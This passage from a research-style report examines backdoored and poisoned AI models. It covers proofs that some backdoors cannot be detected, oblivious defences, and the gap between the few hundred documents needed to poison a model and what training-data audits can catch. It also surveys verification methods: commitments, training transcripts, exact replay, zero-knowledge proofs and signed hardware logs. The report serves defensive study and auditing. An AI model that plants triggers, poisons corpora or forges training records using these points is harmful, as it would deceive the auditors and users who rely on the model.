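When computing time is limited, the answer depends on the class of functions the model belongs to. Any class that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples is also efficiently defendable. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are even easier to defend when all inputs are equally likely. A backdoor that affects few inputs usually has to come at the end of an unusually long series of questions, so the defender only has to count the questions. Counting them is a simple way of judging an answer by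 how the model reached it, as Keenan and colleagues' monitor does for language models.

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, circuits of moderate size are not efficiently defendable, meaning that no efficient monitor can recognise backdoor triggers in all of them. Neural networks can imitate these circuits, so no efficient monitor can recognise triggers in every possible network either. A monitor could still work on the networks that ordinary training produces.

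### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a user might get safe answers from a model without knowing whether it has a backdoor. The paper compares this to handwashing, which removes germs people can't see.

They start from a trick for programs that do arithmetic. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and someone may have rigged its answer to 2 + 3. The user picks a random number, say 40, and asks the program for 2 + 40 and 3 − 40. It returns 42 and 63, and the user then asks for 42 + 63 and gets 5. The user never asks for 2 + 3, so the rigged answer cannot appear. If the program also makes scattered errors, the user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result.

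The same idea works for a model when the correct answers follow a nearly linear rule. To get a safe prediction for one input, the user picks two random points on a line through it, runs the model on both, and extrapolates from the outputs. The user repeats this several times and takes the median. Each point on its own looks like a random input, so a planter could corrupt these answers consistently only by making the whole model less accurate, and the user can check the model's accuracy. The paper has similar methods for rules that are nearly polynomial and for a family of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees.

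A simpler defence averages the model's answers to slightly altered copies of the input. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2022, which works if the user knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes. According to lecture notes from MIT (2026), an attacker can defeat this defence by corrupting every input in the neighbourhood of the target. If the neighbourhood is small, average accuracy barely changes, so the user would not notice.

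*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* assumes nothing about the suspect model except that it is accurate on average, but it does assume that the correct answers have a simple mathematical form. Correct responses to prompts have no such form, so the closest equivalent for a language model might be to paraphrase each prompt before it reaches the model. Paraphrasing would probably break up many fixed strings, as it did in Graf and colleagues' experiments on training text, but a trigger that depends on the topic would survive.

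Christiano and colleagues adapted their voting strategy from Hanneke and colleagues (2022), who used votes to defend against poisoned training examples. Suppose a developer splits a corpus of a billion documents into 1,000 equal parts and trains a separate model on each. If the corpus contains 250 poisoned documents, they can affect at most 250 of the models, and the other 750 can outvote them. The developer does not need to identify the poisoned documents. But each model would learn from only 0.1% of the corpus and would be far weaker than a model trained on all of it, so this is not a practical way to build a frontier model.

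### Do these theorems apply to poisoned web text?

The constructions differ in their payloads and in what the auditor can see, but in each, the planter controls something an outsider does not.

| Construction | What the planter controls | What the trigger does | What the auditor has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker | The finished network | Produces any answer the planter chooses | Queries only |
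| Random features | The random numbers in the hidden layer | Flips a yes-or-no answer | The weights and training data |
| Obfuscated model | The circuit before obfuscation | Switches to a malicious model | The weights |
| Compressing first layer | The random numbers in the first layer | Makes two different inputs look alike | The weights and unlimited computing power |

A developer controls everything in the second column. When the developer is the suspect, the signature construction means that no general method can clear a model by querying it, and no search can recover the trigger from every backdoored model. The other constructions rule out a universal test of the weights. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence of a developer's innocence, and the auditor also needs evidence about how the developer trained the model, including where the random numbers used in training came from.

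The same applies to anyone else with that control, such as an insider who edits the finished weights or a supplier who tampers with the random number generator.

None of this proves that a developer could hide an undetectable backdoor in an ordinary frontier model. Two of the constructions need a layer that stays frozen, but training normally changes all of a language model's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors would survive further training. An auditor can make these constructions harder to use by insisting on a standard design with no obfuscation or frozen random layers.

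An outsider who only publishes text is in a much weaker position. The outsider sees neither the starting weights, which the developer chooses at random, nor the training procedure that turns them into the final weights. To reproduce the signature backdoor, the outsider would have to teach the model to check signatures correctly through documents alone, and none of these papers shows that training on text can do this.

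Unlike these planters, the outsider also leaves evidence in the training data, because poisoning requires changing it. In the random-feature construction, the training data is unaltered, so the auditor learns nothing by inspecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in their sense, and they cite methods that look for a shared statistical trace of the poisoned examples inside the model. Their remark is informal and concerns classifiers, however, and such traces have not made backdoors in language models easy to find.

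Part of the black-box argument still applies when an outsider can only poison the training text. Suppose the poisoned model differed from a clean one only when the input contained one particular string, chosen at random from the 10^25 possible five-token strings. A billion queries of 10,000 tokens each would cover at most 10^13 strings, so the chance of including the trigger would be at most one in a trillion. But the outsider can't guarantee such a precise backdoor. Real models often react to fragments of a trigger or repeat the text they learned it from, and an auditor can look for both.

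The missing theorem would start from an ordinary training procedure whose random numbers the planter can neither choose nor see. It would show that the planter can write a small number of documents for which two statements hold:

1. A model trained on a corpus containing the documents produces the payload when the trigger appears.
2. No efficient test can tell that model's weights from those of a model trained on the same corpus without the documents.

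A stronger version would also give the auditor the corpus, so the poisoned corpus would have to be indistinguishable from a clean one. None of these papers proves either version, or the opposite claim that any backdoor learned from a few hundred documents leaves a trace that an efficient test can find. A proof in either direction would require a mathematical account of what a large model learns from particular documents, which is much harder than designing a network with a backdoor already in it. For a trigger planted by an outsider, an auditor therefore has to estimate the chance of detection from experiments, preferably on models that researchers poisoned during pretraining.

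## Can a developer prove what a model was trained on?

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no test of the weights can catch every backdoor that a dishonest developer could build. An auditor who suspects the developer therefore needs evidence about the training itself. That evidence could support three separate claims:

- Inclusion: the developer trained the model on the data it lists.
- Completeness: the developer trained the model on nothing else.
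- Harmlessness: none of the listed data plants a trigger.

A copyright owner mostly cares whether a particular work was in the training data. An auditor looking for a planted trigger needs proof that the developer has disclosed all the training data and that none of it is harmful. Both are much harder to prove, because a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a trigger, whether they are missing from the disclosed data or hidden within it.

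### Fixing the data before training

A developer can publish a hash of its corpus before training starts. It can't swap in a different corpus later, because nobody can feasibly find a second one with the same hash. A cryptographic commitment also prevents a later swap, and it keeps the data more private. According to *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang et al., 2025), a commitment must be binding, so that the developer can't later claim to have committed to something else, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the data until the developer chooses to.

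A developer can commit to a large corpus with a Merkle tree. The developer hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, and publishes that hash. To prove that one document belongs to a corpus of a billion, the developer reveals the document and about 30 hashes, and the auditor checks that together they produce the published hash.

Publishing a hash of a corpus proves only that the developer had those documents at the time and hasn't changed them since. A dishonest developer could publish the hash of a clean corpus and train the model on a different one.

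### Training transcripts

To connect the data to the weights, the auditor needs a record of the training. Researchers first studied such records as a way to settle who had trained a model. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) treats a forgery as dishonest only if it takes less computation than honest training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a stricter standard, which they call proof-of-training-data. It has to hold even against a developer willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original training. Their protocol has four steps:

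1. The developer gives the auditor a transcript, which consists of the training data, the code and settings, the random seeds, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).
2. The auditor checks the seed. The developer must calculate it from the hashes of all the documents plus a small random number, and the seed then determines both the starting weights and the order of the data.
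3. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint has memorised the data listed just before it.
4. The auditor re-runs any suspicious segments of training, along with a few random ones. A segment is the training between two checkpoints.

The seed makes it hard to invent a dataset that fits real checkpoints, because changing one character in one document would change the order of all the documents. It should also stop a developer from hiding a key in the random starting weights, which some of the undetectable backdoors require.

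The memorisation test relies on the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the score is

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss of W on d

A document's score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. If many listed documents show no jump, the developer probably skipped them. On a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the test could distinguish complete segments from ones missing 5% of their data, using only 1% of the data. The test gives good evidence that the model trained on the listed documents, but it can't show that the list is complete, because the auditor can't test documents the developer left off.

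Re-running can. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the listed data, and compares the result W′ with the developer's next checkpoint W:

error = ‖W′ − W‖ / average distance the weights moved in the two runs

Even an honest developer's error won't be zero, because different processors round numbers differently. The auditor therefore has to allow some tolerance.

### How small an addition can the auditor detect?

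Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint about every 490 million. In one segment between checkpoints, they secretly added either 50% more web text or 5% more text as code. The memorisation test detected neither addition, but the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and re-running it revealed both. With a 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, re-running also detected an addition equal to 1/32 of a segment (about 3%).

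These are the smallest additions Choi and colleagues tried, so their method may be able to detect smaller ones, but a poisoning attack needs far less data. Adding 5% to the GPT-2 segment meant adding about 25 million tokens. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' models contained 420,000 tokens in total, nearly 60 times fewer. The gap would probably be wider for a frontier model. If a developer trained on 15 trillion tokens and saved 1,000 checkpoints, 5% of one segment would be 750 million tokens, or about 446,000 documents of the same average length. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

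The method does better against forged transcripts. A developer might join checkpoints from two training runs to hide what it used in the second. The weights would jump at the join, and the later checkpoints would show no memorisation of the earlier data. The developer could smooth out the jump by inventing checkpoints in between, but these fail the memorisation test.

Such tests matter because the original proof-of-learning scheme can be forged, as *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describe. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that this is serious for an audit because two different records that lead to the same weights can make it appear both that a model was trained on a particular document and that it was not. Choi and colleagues say their protocol handles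 all the published attacks that work at scale, but they have no proof that it is secure against new ones.

### Repeating the training exactly

The tolerance for rounding lets small additions through. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which deals with fine-tuning by outside contractors, warns that a dishonest trainer could accumulate small changes within this tolerance. The alternative is to make training repeatable to the last bit, so that one extra document would visibly change the result.

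In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) did this for the entire pretraining run of a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens. They forced every processor to add numbers in the same order and round them the same way, and they published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundred steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and check whether the hashes match. Training this way was about five times slower than with standard software.

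An exact check can detect an undeclared addition of any size, but only in the training steps that somebody repeats. Repeating a random 1% of the steps would probably catch at least one of 250 undeclared documents if they were spread over different steps, but would almost certainly miss them if they were all in one step. All 250 would easily fit, since a typical step in this run covered 4.7 million tokens, although putting them all in one step may make the poison less effective.

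Repeating 1% of the run would take about 13 days on one processor of the kind used for training. Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will together repeat every step. For a frontier model, that would mean paying for the whole training run again and running it more slowly.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves most of this work to the developer. Its system fingerprints the weights at every update, adds the fingerprint to a signed record, and re-runs a random 1% of the updates while training continues. In models with up to 2 billion parameters, it slowed training by at most 19%. It caught undeclared data almost every time when the amount was large enough to be known to make poisoning work. However, the added data was spread evenly through training, so the result is weak evidence about additions concentrated in a few updates.

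The signed record also lets an auditor check whether the developer trained on a particular text, without seeing the rest of the corpus. This would help someone who already had a copy of a poisoned document. The weak point is the program that signs the record, which runs on the developer's own computer. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume the developer can't alter or imitate the program.

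### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. The developer does nearly all the computation, and the auditor can check the proof in seconds. In principle, a developer could prove that it trained only on the corpus it committed to, while keeping both the corpus and the weights secret.

Proving training steps still takes far too much time and memory to be practical for pretraining. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the largest models for which anyone has done this have 13 billion parameters, and those proofs cover only LoRA fine-tuning. Each step takes two to four minutes to prove, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. The proof has to account for every intermediate number in the step. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this takes 2.9 terabytes of memory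 in total, handled one layer at a time. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs, at 17 to 31 seconds a step, but Xia and colleagues could not find the size of the model used.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model, so they prove a property of the finished model instead. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then picks some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. The main calculations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. An auditor with a suspected poisoned document could use this to check whether a secret model had memorised it, but the proof wouldn't show what else the model trained on.

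Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a more ambitious plan for pretraining in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026). They cite an estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, turning a $100 million run into a $50 trillion one. They propose recording hashes of intermediate results during training, monitoring traffic between machines with a device the auditor controls, and proving only randomly chosen parts of the calculation. They estimate an overhead of 2 to 10% and think a working prototype is about three years away.

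Nobody has built this system, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 unsolved problems. The plan also leaves out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts architectures, which use only part of a model's weights for each token, although many leading models use both.

### Hardware that signs a record

Some processors can provide evidence of what software they run. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the chip uses it to sign a measurement of the software loaded at launch. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how to extend this to training by also signing the code and data loaded later. An auditor could then compare the signed log with the corpus the developer disclosed.

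This takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the protection slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by less than 7% and a 70-billion-parameter one hardly at all, but those figures are for answering prompts, not training. Scale has been another obstacle, because frontier training uses hundreds or thousands of graphics processors. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that the protection did not yet work across several processors. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system that encrypts the links between processors.

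Older hardware often protects only the main processor, which is too slow to train a large model. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) instead runs the training on ordinary graphics processors and uses a small protected program to spot-check their results.

An auditor who relies on signed logs has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever guards the machines. Nvidia does not claim that its version can withstand sophisticated physical tampering. This is a serious gap when the developer is the suspect, because the developer may own the building and have physical access to the machines.

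| Approach | Largest model shown | Added cost | What the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript with approximate re-running | 1 billion parameters, but 124 million for undeclared additions | 1.3% of training computation, plus the re-runs | That no forged transcript passes the tests |
| Exact re-running | 1.6 billion | Training about 5 times slower, plus the re-runs | That honest auditors repeat enough steps |
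| Signed record with 1% of updates re-run | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time | A scrambled program on the developer's computer |
| Zero-knowledge proof of each step | 13 billion, fine-tuning only | About 1,000 times the step | Cryptographic assumptions |
| Signed hardware logs | 70 billion, answering prompts only | Under 7% | The chip's manufacturer and whoever guards the machines |

### A true record of poisoned data

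Even a perfect version of any of these methods would prove only what data the model was trained on, not that the data was harmless. If an outsider had planted 250 poisoned documents in the crawl, the developer's list would include them, the hashes would match, and every re-run would succeed.

*OPEN-1B* shows how this could happen. Its developers, Donaghy and colleagues, rely on four public datasets, mostly web text, and on the filtering already done by the datasets' maintainers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found a page from a crawler trap in FineWeb, from which one of the four was derived. Donaghy and colleagues can prove that they added nothing secretly, but an auditor would still have to search their 332 million documents for poison. The record also can't show whether a page changed between when someone listed its address and when someone downloaded it.

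Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that a developer could prove claims about a corpus's content, such as that a public classifier flags less than a certain share of it. They propose estimating that share from a sample. Like any spot check, this can rule out a few hundred poisoned documents only if the sample is enormous and the classifier recognises the poison.

A complete record would still help the auditor, who would know exactly what to search and could rule out a hidden part of the corpus. It could also expose an insider who edited the weights after training, because the released model would no longer match the last entry. But most of these records stop before reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training data. Choi and colleagues' protocol can't cover this stage because it needs the data to be fixed in advance.

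### What outsiders can get today

Fully open models offer the most evidence of what they were trained on. The developers of OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia publish their training data, so anyone can search it for planted documents, and OLMo's users have a tool for tracing answers back to the text. But except for *OPEN-1B*, outsiders can't confirm exactly that the published data produced the published weights, and none of these models is at the frontier.

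For most other models, the public gets only summaries of the training data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish such a summary. Under the European Commission's 2025 template, it must name the main public datasets used and list the top 10% of scraped web domains, ranked by amount of content. The summary could reveal that a developer used a dataset with a known weakness, but nobody could search it for planted documents, because it contains none of the training text. A small site set up to spread poisoned text would probably not make the list, and a comment planted on a large site wouldn't show up because the list gives only the site's domain.

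California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and requires even less detail about individual websites. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including where they came from, roughly how large they are, when they were collected and whether anyone cleaned or modified them. The dates could help an auditor narrow down which crawl to examine, but the summary alone isn't enough to find a poisoned document.

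Outside evaluators may now have more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from the nonprofit METR access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each with an agreed scope. These evaluators could look for planted documents only if their access covers the pretraining corpus, which employee-like access does not guarantee. To check that the corpus is complete, they would also need the checkpoints, the original training logs, and enough computing power to re-run parts of training.
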